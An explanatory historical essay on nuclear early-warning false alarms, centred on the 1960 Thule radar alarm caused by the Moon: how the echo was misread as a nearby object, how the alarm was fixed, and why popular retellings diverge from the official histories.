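# False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems: the Thule radar incident of 1960 and its lessons for automated threat detection

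## How do missile warning systems work, and what counts as a false alarm?

An early-warning system consists of the sensors, computers, communication links and people that detect a missile attack and report it before the weapons land. The first such systems were designed to detect bombers. The United States and Canada completed a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic in 1957, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). By then the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes, and the Arctic radars could not detect it. The US Air Force responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which had radar stations at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Thule went into service on 30 September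 1960. Five days later it produced a warning of a possible missile attack because its radar had picked up the Moon.

American and Soviet systems have since reported other attacks that were not happening. The danger of each report depended on what its recipients could do and how quickly they had to act.

### From sensor to head of government

After several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, two US senators investigated the American warning chain and published an unusually detailed account of it. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, begin with the satellites, which detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and compare it with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Radars then pick up the missile itself. Computers at the radar sites and satellite ground stations process the data and send it on to the command posts, of which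 there were four in 1980:

- NORAD in Colorado, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America
- Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles
- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon
- a backup to the Pentagon center, in Maryland

Data from the satellites and from PAVE PAWS, the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, went to all four posts at the same time. Data from the other sensors, including BMEWS, went only to NORAD, whose staff analyzed it and passed on the result. An officer at SAC could therefore check a reported submarine attack against the sensors' own data, but had only NORAD's analysis for an ICBM detected by a BMEWS radar.

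If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts opened a conference call. The lowest level, a missile display conference, involved the duty officers. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 to evaluate a possible threat to North America. Some of the routine ones were held only because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor. The next level, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could direct first steps to protect the forces. There were four of these between October 1979 and June 1980. The highest level, the missile attack conference, included the president. Nobody had convened one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

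Officers low in the chain of command could take precautions without waiting for orders from above. SAC's duty officer could order bomber crews to their aircraft, and until the summer of 1980 had instructions to do so on any indication of attack. NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed. Only the president could, and still can, order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), after a warning today the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other advisers.

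The Soviet chain ended in a "preliminary command" rather than a launch order. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the chain in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents are available. A satellite alarm went from the satellite command center to the early-warning army, then to the Air Defense Forces, then to the General Staff. The duty officer there would set up a call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command to switch on the launch system, which in peacetime is physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions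 on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to respond.

### The time available

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. The defender's warning time depends on how early in the flight a sensor detects the missile. The figures below come from *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a once top-secret history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon, and *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

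| Sensor | In service from | What it detects | Warning before impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMEWS radars | 1960 | ICBMs in flight, at up to about 3,000 miles | About 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars | Late 1960s, in part | Missiles from submarines, out to about 750 nautical miles | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Infrared satellites | 1971 | Burning rocket motors, within minutes of launch | 25 to 30 minutes |

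BMEWS misses the first half of an ICBM's flight because a ground radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Satellites recover most of that warning time. They help less against a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast, because the flight is so short that even instant detection gives little warning. Hart and Goldwater added that submarine missiles could destroy many of the sensors and command posts before the ICBMs arrived.

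The president gets only part of the warning time. Officers have to assess the data and reach the president, and a launch order takes time to carry out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on command and control of nuclear forces gives analysts' estimate of what is left: less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was working with a tighter figure when a false alarm woke him in November 1979. By the account that the National Security Archive reprints, he understood the president to have between three and seven minutes. (That range happens to match the coastal radars' warning time, but it measures something else.)

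### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead has exploded. The argument for it is that silos are fixed and an enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles inside them. The argument against it is that the president must rely entirely on the warning system, with no physical damage to confirm the attack, and cannot recall the missiles after launch.

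A government can also absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards, which strategists call riding it out, or wait for the first explosions and fire while the attack is still under way. According to Podvig, Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, rejected it in favor of riding out an attack, and began moving in the early 1980s towards firing after the first detonations. He cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If a government considers that enough, it has little reason to launch quickly.

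So the pressure comes from the plan as much as from the missile's flight time. A "launch under attack" option became part of US war planning in the late 1970s. According to the National Security Archive, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought it weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Wright (2015) argues in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the United States does not need the option, because its submarines could retaliate whatever happened to the silos. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, the Russian analyst Vladimir Dvorkin (2015) urges the US and Russian presidents to abandon launch on warning jointly and to stop rehearsing it.

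In the early 1960s SAC kept half its bomber force on 15-minute ground alert, which matched the warning time from BMEWS. Wainstein and colleagues point out that commanders could send bombers up on a doubtful warning and then recall them, which they could not do with missiles. Most of what US forces did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 was also reversible. Bomber crews started their engines and later shut them down. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

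Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts as prudent and noted that an attack would have required many more steps, all under senior control. That seems right about the American side, but the other side may be watching. When journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might react to signs of an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defense official declined to rule it out. Recalling the aircraft would not necessarily change what those officers had already concluded.

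### False alarms and missed attacks

A false alarm, or false warning, is a report of an attack that is not taking place. The opposite error is a missed attack, a real one that the system fails to report. With a given set of sensors, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose a satellite detects a bright infrared source, and the computer must decide whether the source matches a known missile signature closely enough to report. If the designers require a very close match, the computer will reject most fires and reflections, but it may also reject a real missile that burns in an unfamiliar way. With a looser match, the computer will report that missile, along with many reflections. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem", and the United States chose to keep the system sensitive and have people sort through the results.

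Missed detections are harder to count than false alarms because they don't prompt a conference. Wainstein and colleagues give a figure for one experimental system, which bounced radio signals between the ground and the upper atmosphere to detect rising missiles. In 1966 and 1967 it detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM tests and missed the other 12. The United States put it into service in 1968.

Better information can ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. The main method is independent confirmation, which means that sensors working on different physical principles must detect the same threat before anyone believes a warning. The US military calls this dual phenomenology, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command, control and communications gives radar and infrared satellites as the standard pair. An infrared sensor may mistake sunlight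 on a cloud for a rocket motor, but the sunlight will not produce a radar track heading for North America.

If satellites give about 27 minutes of warning and BMEWS about 15, an officer who waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning loses roughly 12 minutes. Strictly requiring both kinds of sensor to detect an attack also risks missing a real one, because one kind may be out of order or already destroyed.

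The number of false alarms depends on how far up the chain of command a signal must go before it counts. If every conference on a possible threat qualifies, the United States had about three every two weeks in 1979. Counting only threat assessment conferences gives four in nine months, one of which concerned missiles that the Soviet Union had actually launched in a training exercise. Under the definition used here, a signal that duty officers dismiss before anyone reports an attack is not a false alarm. A near miss is a false alarm said to have come close to causing a nuclear response, and an alarm can reach the top of the chain without being one. Podvig finds that Soviet alarms reached the General Staff's command post with some regularity, and whether a particular case was a near miss is often disputed.

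### Three sources of error

Some false alarms start when a sensor detects a real object or heat source and the system mistakes it for a missile. The Moon caused one such alarm in 1960. In October 1979, a radar looking for submarine-launched missiles picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false report of a launch and an impact.

Other false alarms start in the warning system's own equipment, with nothing in the sky. In November 1979, simulated attack data got into NORAD's live computers, and in June 1980 a faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater's investigation that a computer or communications device might send out false information two or three times a year.

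People can also misjudge a correct detection. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large research rocket that Norway had launched towards the North Pole. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig's best explanation for the alarm is that the notice never reached the radar's operators.

Each source of error needs its own remedy. A second type of sensor will show that radar echoes from the Moon are not missiles, but it won't reveal a faulty chip later in the system unless the command post can also see the sensors' own data. In the Norwegian case, a second sensor would have detected the same rocket. A false alarm can also have more than one source. In the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, software reportedly mishandled a real satellite signal in difficult lighting.

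### Warning systems in 2026

The warning systems that matter most for nuclear war in 2026 belong to the United States, Russia and China. The American system combines infrared satellites from a series in service since 2011 with radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. Official practice is to seek independent confirmation of a warning. The United States has long kept its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes. The Pentagon was reviewing its nuclear strategy in August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

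Russia's radars are in better shape than its satellites. *Early warning*, a status page from Podvig's project, lists working radars at eleven sites, one of them in Belarus, but only four satellites that may have been operational in January 2026. Reliable detection would probably require ten. Outside observers infer the satellites' condition from their orbits, and that winter their estimates ranged from one working satellite to four. Podvig argues that satellites could confirm an attack for the Soviet Union but could not give it more time to decide. If that is still true for Russia, the shortage of satellites affects its ability to cross-check its radars more than the time it has to decide. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision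 extended this to massive launches of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording allows launch on warning but does not show that Russia prefers it, and he suspects that the basic Soviet procedure is still in place.

The Pentagon judges that China is moving towards launch on warning. The Heritage Foundation's summary of the Pentagon's findings lists satellites that can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds, probably more than 100 silos already loaded with missiles, and a December 2024 exercise in which Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession. Beijing has acknowledged only that it is improving early warning and rapid response, which does not confirm the claim, as the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* points out. It is not known whether China requires independent confirmation of a warning. Richter and Tom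 (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably does not, because Chinese military researchers write mostly about speed and about merging data from different sensors into a single assessment, which can hide whether two sensors agreed. They rely on open journals and concede that this evidence does not support high confidence about the rules Chinese officers actually follow.

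## What happened at Thule on 5 October 1960?

In October 1960, BMEWS had one working site, 12 miles from Thule Air Base on the west coast of Greenland. About 700 employees of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the main contractor, ran and maintained it around the clock. The fullest official account of the false alarm, which is less dramatic than popular versions, comes from the US Air Defense Command, which took over the site in 1962. According to Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the rising Moon set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD's command center, and the staff there dismissed it because the system had not predicted any impacts.

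### The radars and their fans

Thule had four AN/FPS-50 detection radars, each with a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. A fast switch fed radio energy to one horn after another along a row in front of the reflector, which swept a narrow beam across 40 degrees of the horizon within a few seconds. Together the four radars covered 160 degrees, over northern Europe and north central Asia.

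Each radar swept its beams at two angles, about 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, forming two thin, wide sheets of coverage called fans. A missile climbing over the horizon would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. At each crossing, the radar would measure the missile's direction and distance, and its speed of approach from the change in the echo's frequency.

Two positions and the time between them give an object's speed and course. Once a missile's engines have stopped, almost nothing but gravity affects its path until it re-enters the atmosphere. A computer could therefore extend the path backwards to the launch site and forwards to an impact prediction, a calculation of where and when the missile would land.

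With only two crossings to work from, the impact prediction was accurate only to within a few hundred miles, according to ODDR&E's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), a review by the Pentagon's research and engineering office. A second type of radar, the AN/FPS-49, had a steerable dish. It could track one object and predict its impact to within a few miles, but it could not handle many objects at once. One of its purposes was to reduce false alarms.

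Thule had no tracking radar when the false alarm occurred in October 1960 because the Defense Department had capped spending on Thule, Clear and the NORAD display at $822.7 million. The Air Force had originally planned three trackers for the site and three fans, instead of two, on each detection radar. Ray records that after the cap, the Air Force dropped the third fan and put off the trackers. It approved a single tracker for Thule in August 1960, and construction began that October.

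### Why the Moon could look like a nearby object

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from an object at distance R returns after 2R/c seconds, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. The detection radars had a rated range of 2,500 nautical miles, or 4,630 kilometers, and an echo from that distance takes about 0.03 seconds. The Moon is on average 384,400 kilometers away, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds.

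A rough estimate shows that the Moon's echo was also strong. The Millstone radar in Massachusetts, the model for the BMEWS trackers, was designed to detect an object of one square meter at 4,800 kilometers (Stone and Banner, 2000, *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*). The Moon is 80 times farther away. Because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, the same object at the Moon's distance would return an echo about 41 million times weaker. But the Moon's face covers about 9.5 trillion square meters. Even if the Moon reflected only a few percent of the radar's energy, its echo would be thousands of times stronger than that of the one-square-meter object at 4,800 kilometers.

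Radar engineers already knew that a radar of this power could reach the Moon and get a usable signal back. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which built Millstone and designed much of the signal processing for BMEWS, had shown this in June 1959, sixteen months before the alarm. It used Millstone to bounce a recorded greeting from President Eisenhower off the Moon to the Canadian prime minister, for the opening of a twin radar in Saskatchewan. But the designers of BMEWS apparently did not work out what the Thule computers would do with such an echo.

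The difficulty was that the radar did not wait 2.6 seconds between pulses. ARMSNET's *AN/FPS-50*, a database entry and so a secondary source, gives a rate of 27 pulses a second. From that rate:

- The time between pulses is 1/27, or 0.037 seconds.
- An echo can return before the next pulse leaves only if the object is within c × 0.037 / 2, or about 5,550 kilometers.
- The Moon's echo arrives 2.564 / 0.037, or about 69.2, pulse intervals after its own pulse left.

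The distance of 5,550 kilometers is almost exactly 3,000 nautical miles, the range that FAS's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS)* gives for the same type of radar at Clear. This agreement makes the pulse rate believable.

By the time a pulse came back from the Moon, the radar had sent 69 more. If the equipment timed each echo from the latest pulse, it measured a delay of only about 0.2 intervals, or 0.009 seconds, which corresponds to an object about 1,300 kilometers away. The actual reading that night may have been different, because the Moon's distance varies by tens of thousands of kilometers over a month, and each change of 5,550 kilometers takes the false reading through its whole range. But the false reading could never exceed 5,550 kilometers, so the Moon would always appear to be at a distance where a missile might be.

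The beam kept moving, so the echo registered at full strength only if the radar was pointing at the Moon again when the echo returned. It is hard to say how often that happened without the exact timing of the sweeps. An echo thousands of times stronger than needed for detection might have registered even when the beam was somewhat off target.

### The alarm

In Ray's chronology, Thule reported on 5 October, days after the site went into service, that something had penetrated the lower fan. Twenty minutes later, it reported a penetration of the upper fan. The alarm at the NORAD command center in Colorado Springs reached level five, the highest at the time. No impact prediction followed, and NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

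Wainstein and colleagues agree that there was no impact prediction, and add that SAC also treated the alarm as false. However, they place the echoes in only one of the fans and do not mention a second crossing.

The staff at NORAD would have had good reason to find the alarm odd. Their display had places for the predicted impact areas and the minutes until the next impact, but the level-five alarm came with nothing to enter in either. The official histories do not make clear how the system calculated the level. The system must have been able to reach the top level without a predicted impact, so the level may have depended mostly on how many detections the radars reported.

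A technician's memoir, *BMEWS - 510 Full Days* (McManus, 1996), fits that reading. McManus writes that echoes from the Moon swamped the site's computers and sent out thousands of threat warnings, although the echoes' angles, speeds and frequency shifts did not match those of a missile. McManus came to Thule to work on the tracking radar, which did not exist in October 1960, and so probably heard the story from colleagues.

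Stone and Banner describe a check at the radar site, although they date the alarm to 6 September, almost a month before the date in the official histories. In their account, the warnings began at the lowest level and quickly rose to the maximum. Before NORAD could alert the president or SAC's bombers, its staff had to confirm the warning with the site by telephone. An Air Force captain at Thule suspected a malfunction, asked for time, and switched off the transmitter for the sector producing the alarms. When the echoes stopped, the captain concluded that they had come from the Moon.

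As described, that test could not have settled the matter, because echoes from a missile would also have stopped once the transmitter was off. The last echo from a missile within range would have arrived within about 0.03 seconds, while echoes from the Moon would have kept arriving for another 2.6 seconds. An attentive operator could have noticed that lag and concluded that the echoes were not from a missile, but Stone and Banner do not mention a lag.

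### The Moon's climb and a missile's

The lack of an impact prediction makes sense when the Moon's climb is compared with a missile's. At 3,000 kilometers from Thule, the radar's two fans are an estimated 180 kilometers apart. A missile at that distance, moving upwards across the radar's line of sight at 3 kilometers a second, would get from one fan to the other in about a minute. A different trajectory might take half or twice as long.

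The Moon is far slower. The Earth's rotation carries it across the sky at about 14.5 degrees an hour, but so far north most of that motion is sideways. Its rate of climb is at most 14.5 degrees an hour multiplied by the cosine of the latitude. At Thule, 76.6 degrees north, that is about 3.4 degrees an hour. The Moon needs at least about an hour to climb the 3.5 degrees between the fans.

Suppose the computer had a false distance of 3,000 kilometers for the Moon. An object rising so slowly at that distance would gain height at about 50 meters a second, while a missile travels at several kilometers a second. Nothing can coast through space that slowly without falling. A computer fitting a missile's path to the two crossings would have found none that worked, which is probably why no impact prediction appeared. If Wainstein and colleagues are right that the Moon registered in only one fan, the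 explanation is simpler because the computer never had a second crossing to fit.

The estimate also implies that the 20 minutes in the official chronology cannot be the time between the first report from the lower fan and the first from the upper one, because the Moon could have climbed little more than one degree in that time.

The 20 minutes could be the length of the quiet period between the two sets of reports. The fans were about one degree thick, according to ARMSNET, and the Moon is half a degree across, so the Moon had to climb only two degrees after its lower edge left the lower fan before its upper edge touched the upper one. That still takes at least 35 minutes. For the gap to be only 20 minutes, each fan would have to detect the Moon nearly a degree above or below the fan's center, about twice as far out as the beam's nominal edge. This is possible with such a strong echo. The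 number may also be wrong, since Ray was writing several years later from other reports. Even a 20-minute gap is far too long for a missile, which would have been most of the way to its target by then.

A tracking radar could have followed the supposed missile continuously, and within a minute or so the operators would have seen that it was barely climbing. With only the detection radars, they had to wait to see whether the object reached the upper fan on time.

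### Keeping the Moon out of the computer

The permanent fix stopped the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer at all. RCA had first proposed what Stone and Banner call a low-perigee test. Perigee is the lowest point of an orbit around the Earth. They do not explain the test, but it presumably relied on the Moon's apparent slowness. An object that seems almost motionless would fall nearly straight down, and if the ground were not in the way, its path would pass much closer to the Earth's center than a real missile's. The test removed most of the false alarms from the Moon, but not all.

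In December 1960 Lincoln Laboratory sent a team to Thule to look into this and other problems. One member realized that the radar could change its operating frequency about every two seconds. An echo from a missile returns within 0.03 seconds, almost always before the change, but the Moon's echo takes 2.6 seconds, and by then the receiver has moved to another frequency and can't pick it up. The team presented the idea to NORAD's commander on 20 January 1961. After this change and other improvements to the radar, the Moon stopped causing false alarms.

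The method requires the radar to rotate through at least three frequencies. With only two, a pulse sent near the end of one two-second period would return from the Moon after the next period had finished, when the radar was back on the original frequency. At each change, the radar misses only the echoes already on their way back, which at 27 pulses a second is about one pulse in 54.

RCA's test had to use a path that the computer calculated from a false distance. Changing the radar's frequency requires no such calculation. It excludes any object so distant that its echo returns after the change, however the object appears to be moving, and it can exclude a missile within range for at most an instant.

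McManus remembers the device as the "Moon Gater" and says it shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half, which would also work. Technicians turned it on when they expected the Moon to rise in one of the site's sectors. The shifts left the receivers slightly out of tune, so the status lights in the control room routinely went from green to yellow, the color for a marginal component.

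### The next false alarms

The Air Force had thought about false alarms from the beginning. In its requirement of 7 November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, it asked for a system that would reject those caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Lincoln Laboratory then used Millstone to measure how echoes from meteors and the aurora would affect a radar's false alarm rate. Neither meteors nor the aurora appear among the causes that Ray lists for 1960 and 1961. That may mean the preparation worked. (The Sun did cause serious trouble later, during a solar storm in 1967.)

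After the false alarm caused by the Moon, Thule began producing false reports of objects in a single fan. Investigators traced them to electrical interference from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from signal generators, which technicians used to test the receivers by feeding them artificial radio signals. The Air Force fitted interference suppressors to the vehicles it allowed near the reflectors and restricted the signal generators to closed, shielded rooms.

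NORAD took no undue action in response to these reports, and the two fans help explain why. A missile heading for North America should normally cross both fans in the right order, about a minute apart. Interference from a passing truck is unlikely to follow that pattern.

Satellites and their fragments were harder to dismiss. They were real objects that crossed both fans at speeds not very different from a missile's. Unlike an ICBM's path, a satellite's orbit does not meet the ground, but the detection radars could calculate only roughly whether an object's path did. By 1961 there were enough satellites and debris to trigger unnecessary alarms at both Thule and Clear, which, according to NORAD, had begun operating only on 30 June. In July the Air Force installed a modification at both sites that kept satellite data from generating alarms, although Ray does not describe how it worked.

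So the check that had ruled out the Moon and the interference as missiles was unreliable for satellites. A missing second crossing, or one that came many minutes after the first, was good evidence against a missile, but two crossings at a plausible interval were much weaker evidence for one, because a growing number of harmless objects could also produce them.

ODDR&E reviewed the system in April 1961, after the interim fixes but before the satellite modification. It acknowledged problems with Thule's data, "particularly with regard to false alarm rates", but attributed them to the usual difficulties of bringing a complex system into service and expected the Air Force to overcome them. It also expected Thule's new tracker to reduce false alarms by letting operators identify selected objects with more confidence.

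RCA's crews finished building that tracker in July 1961, and testing continued until December. ODDR&E thought a tracker at Clear would help in the same way and estimated that it would cost about $20 million. The Pentagon had authorized one but had not funded it. In late 1963 the Air Force obtained authorization for an improved model at Clear, which it expected to have working around mid-1966.

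## Why do accounts of the Thule alarm disagree?

All accounts of the Thule alarm agree that the radar picked up the Moon and that NORAD's officers correctly decided no attack was under way. They differ on how big the attack looked, how the officers knew the alarm was false, and what US forces did in the meantime. Some of the wilder details look like misreadings of real facts. For instance, writers have probably counted radar reports as missiles and mistaken a reading on a display for an order to the forces.

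For many years, popular writers had mainly journalism and drama to draw on, because the official historians' studies were classified. Newspapers covered the alarm in late 1960, and John Hubbell retold the story in *Reader's Digest* in 1961. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a front-page story in the *Washington Star*, called it "well-publicized". CBS also re-enacted it on television.

### One missile or a thousand

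Accounts differ on how many objects the radar reported. Fryklund wrote that it had falsely signaled a single ICBM. In the CBS version, which Time reviewed during the Kennedy presidency, more than a hundred objects came over the pole. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, an April 2015 fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, refers to "dozens" of missiles and cites Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013). *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, from the popular history site Today I Found Out, puts the number at nearly 1,000.

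Neither official history gives a number, and there may never have been a single correct one. The Moon climbs so slowly at Thule that it would have stayed in the lower fan for at least 26 minutes. The beam would have crossed it more than 300 times at one sweep every five seconds, or about 800 times at one sweep every two seconds.

If the computer treated each of those echoes as a new object, the count would have started at one and climbed into the hundreds, so the number of "missiles" would have depended on when somebody looked. A real missile 3,000 kilometers away, rising at 3 kilometers a second, would pass out of the same radar fan in about 17 seconds, so the designers had little reason to expect hundreds of echoes from one object.

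### Level five, DEFCON 1 and 99.9 percent

Ray confirms that the alarm reached level five, then the highest. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported this as NORAD going to "its maximum alert level", which is different. The alarm level graded the threat the radar data seemed to show. An alert level describes how ready the forces are, and a commander has to order it, so the display could reach level five without any aircraft moving.

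Forum user Grugore goes further in *How a computer glitch almost destroyed the world*, claiming that somebody ordered DEFCON 1, the highest readiness condition in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's system. Grugore was paraphrasing Annie Jacobsen's *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015), a history of the Pentagon's research agency. Neither official history mentions such an order. The alarm scale peaked at 5 and the DEFCON scale at 1, so a writer who knew only that the alarm had reached its maximum could easily have converted it into DEFCON 1. NORAD may not have been using the Joint Chiefs' conditions at the time. It recorded in its history of late 1959 that it was keeping its own system for the time being, and that it asked for approval to switch in January 1960.

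The claim that the computers were 99.9 percent certain of an attack is harder to trace. Wright repeated it on 5 October 2015 without giving a source. Jacobsen's book had come out three weeks earlier, and Grugore's paraphrase of the book includes the same number. The figure may well predate both Wright and Jacobsen, but it does not appear in the two official histories, in Fryklund's article or in *Time*'s review.

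It may have started as a description of the scale. In Jacobsen's version, level five meant that the site was almost positive an attack was under way, and 99.9 percent is the kind of number a briefing officer might attach to "almost positive". If so, somebody chose the number before the radar had detected anything, and it was not a calculation from that day's echoes. (Even a calculated confidence would not have been the probability of an attack.)

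### Slemon's question

The best-known part of the story concerns Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian officer who was NORAD's deputy commander. In the version that goes back to Jacobsen, the officer on duty, Colonel Robert Gould, could not reach NORAD's commander, General Laurence Kuter, who was on an aircraft, so he telephoned Slemon. NORAD's intelligence chief, Brigadier General Harris Hull, joined the call. Slemon asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Hull said that he was at the United Nations in New York and that there was no intelligence of preparations for an attack. Slemon concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to bomb the country its leader was visiting.

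Khrushchev was in New York, and asking where he was made sense because the answer did not depend on the radar. In Jacobsen's version, the computer reportedly showed the objects about 2,200 miles away because it displayed only a remainder of the true distance. The radar's pulse timing would have produced that kind of error, so somebody who understood the equipment probably contributed to the story. That makes the technical part more credible, but it doesn't confirm the telephone call.

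The retellings disagree even on where Slemon was. Today I Found Out puts him at North Bay, Ontario, and Grugore in Ottawa. Today I Found Out also makes several claims that do not fit 1960:

- It places Gould inside Cheyenne Mountain, but NORAD's command center was still in a windowless three-story building at Ent Air Force Base.
- It adds that the radars at Clear and Fylingdales could not confirm the attack. Neither was working yet.
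- It has US intelligence aware of only four Soviet ICBMs. Ray records that earlier intelligence estimates had expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch 100 by 1960, so the figure of four may be hindsight.
- It gives Slemon the authority to order a nuclear strike. The bombers and missiles belonged to SAC.

The story about Slemon and Khrushchev may come from the press coverage of 1960 or from Hubbell's article, which appeared while the officers' memories were fresh. It predates Schlosser's and Jacobsen's books, since an aviation website was calling Slemon "a nuclear hero" by 2006. But the official histories attribute NORAD's decision only to the missing impact predictions. The CBS version gives the same reason and adds that the computers showed no launch point. Slemon may also have asked about Khrushchev, but nothing suggests that the outcome depended on the answer.

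### Who recognized the Moon?

The accounts credit different people. *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile in *Time*, credits its subject, Brainerd Holmes, an engineer who had managed the BMEWS project and was by then in charge of sending astronauts to the Moon. It says that a telephone call got Holmes out of bed in New Jersey, and that he realized what the signals were when he heard them described. Stone and Banner credit the Air Force captain at Thule who switched off a transmitter. In Grugore's paraphrase, somebody at Thule looked out of the window and saw a full Moon coming over the horizon.

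The Moon's position provides a rough check on these accounts. On 5 October, it would have reached the lower fan of Thule's radar at about 22:40 Greenwich time, which was mid-afternoon in Colorado and about 6:40 in the evening in New Jersey. That is early for Holmes to have been in bed, although the call could have come hours later.

The window story fits the astronomy better. The Moon had been above the horizon for more than an hour when it entered the lower fan, and it would have been hard to miss in clear weather. But anyone who saw it would have connected it to the echoes only if they already suspected that the radar could reach that far. Wainstein and colleagues say only that a later investigation identified the Moon as the source. NORAD could decide that there was no attack without knowing what the radar had detected, so more than one person may have worked out the cause afterwards.

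### What the alarm could have set in motion

The most dramatic version comes from Marc Ian Barasch's *The Little Black Book of Atomic War*, which the Danish peace group Det danske Fredsakademi quotes in its *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*. In Barasch's account, aircraft scramble, crews fuel missiles and an officer recalls that "Fingers were definitely placed on buttons." Barasch calls the radar White Alice, but White Alice was a communications network in Alaska. Ray notes that one of the routes for data from Clear ran partly over that network from June 1961. This link with BMEWS may explain why the name became attached to Thule.

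On 5 October the warning system was only partly finished. Ray dates Thule's initial capability to 1 October, a day later than the other official histories do, and says the equipment still needed final calibration and a series of tests. The Air Force declared the site manually operable on 31 December 1960 and automatically operable on 30 January 1961.

It is unclear how Thule's data reached NORAD in October. Ray says in one place that the undersea cable from Thule was in use by September 1960, and in others that the cable route and the data links were completed only in December. According to NORAD's history for early 1961, the displays at both NORAD and SAC reached initial capability on 30 September. Perhaps the links carried voice and teletype messages first and automatic data later. The site at Clear started that way in 1961. Staff there read the warnings off the site's computer and sent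 them by voice or teletype, and others entered them by hand into NORAD's display. If Thule did the same, several people handled the warnings caused by the Moon's echoes before they appeared in Colorado.

SAC had less direct access to the radar data than NORAD did. According to Wainstein and colleagues, work on SAC's display began only in September 1960. The Air Force had also rejected a plan to send warnings to SAC directly from the radar, so NORAD would pass them on instead. When SAC treated the alarm as false, it was therefore probably relying on NORAD's judgment rather than checking separately.

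If NORAD had believed the warning, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, could have ordered the alert bombers to the runways or into the air. According to Fryklund, SAC was then still working towards having a third of its bombers ready to leave within 15 minutes. Crews that took off would have turned back unless they received a further order to attack. SAC and the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before sending that order.

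Missiles allowed no such delay after launch, but according to Wainstein and colleagues, crews could respond to a warning by starting the countdown and holding it shortly before firing. In 1960 SAC had only a handful of ICBMs, and crews loaded their liquid fuel shortly before launch. In principle, crews could therefore have fueled missiles as a precaution, as Barasch describes, and still have reversed the step.

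There is little evidence about what the bombers did. *Time*'s profile of Holmes says they were "poised on the runways". Fryklund says that SAC "responded quickly" to the Moon alarm but stopped well short of war. Bombers certainly went to the runways in November 1961, when SAC lost contact with both Thule and NORAD, and Fryklund broke that story in April 1962. *Time* published its profile later the same year and may have mixed up the two alarms. Fryklund also mentioned the Moon alarm in the article on the 1961 alarm, and would presumably have said so if bombers had gone to the runways in 1960 too.

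### How far to trust the calm version

The official historians had reasons to prefer a calm account. Ray worked for the command that took over the site in 1962, and presents false alarms as the first major obstacle that BMEWS "encountered and resolved". Ray cites the final program report of RCA, the main contractor, and Air Defense Command's own histories for this part of the history.

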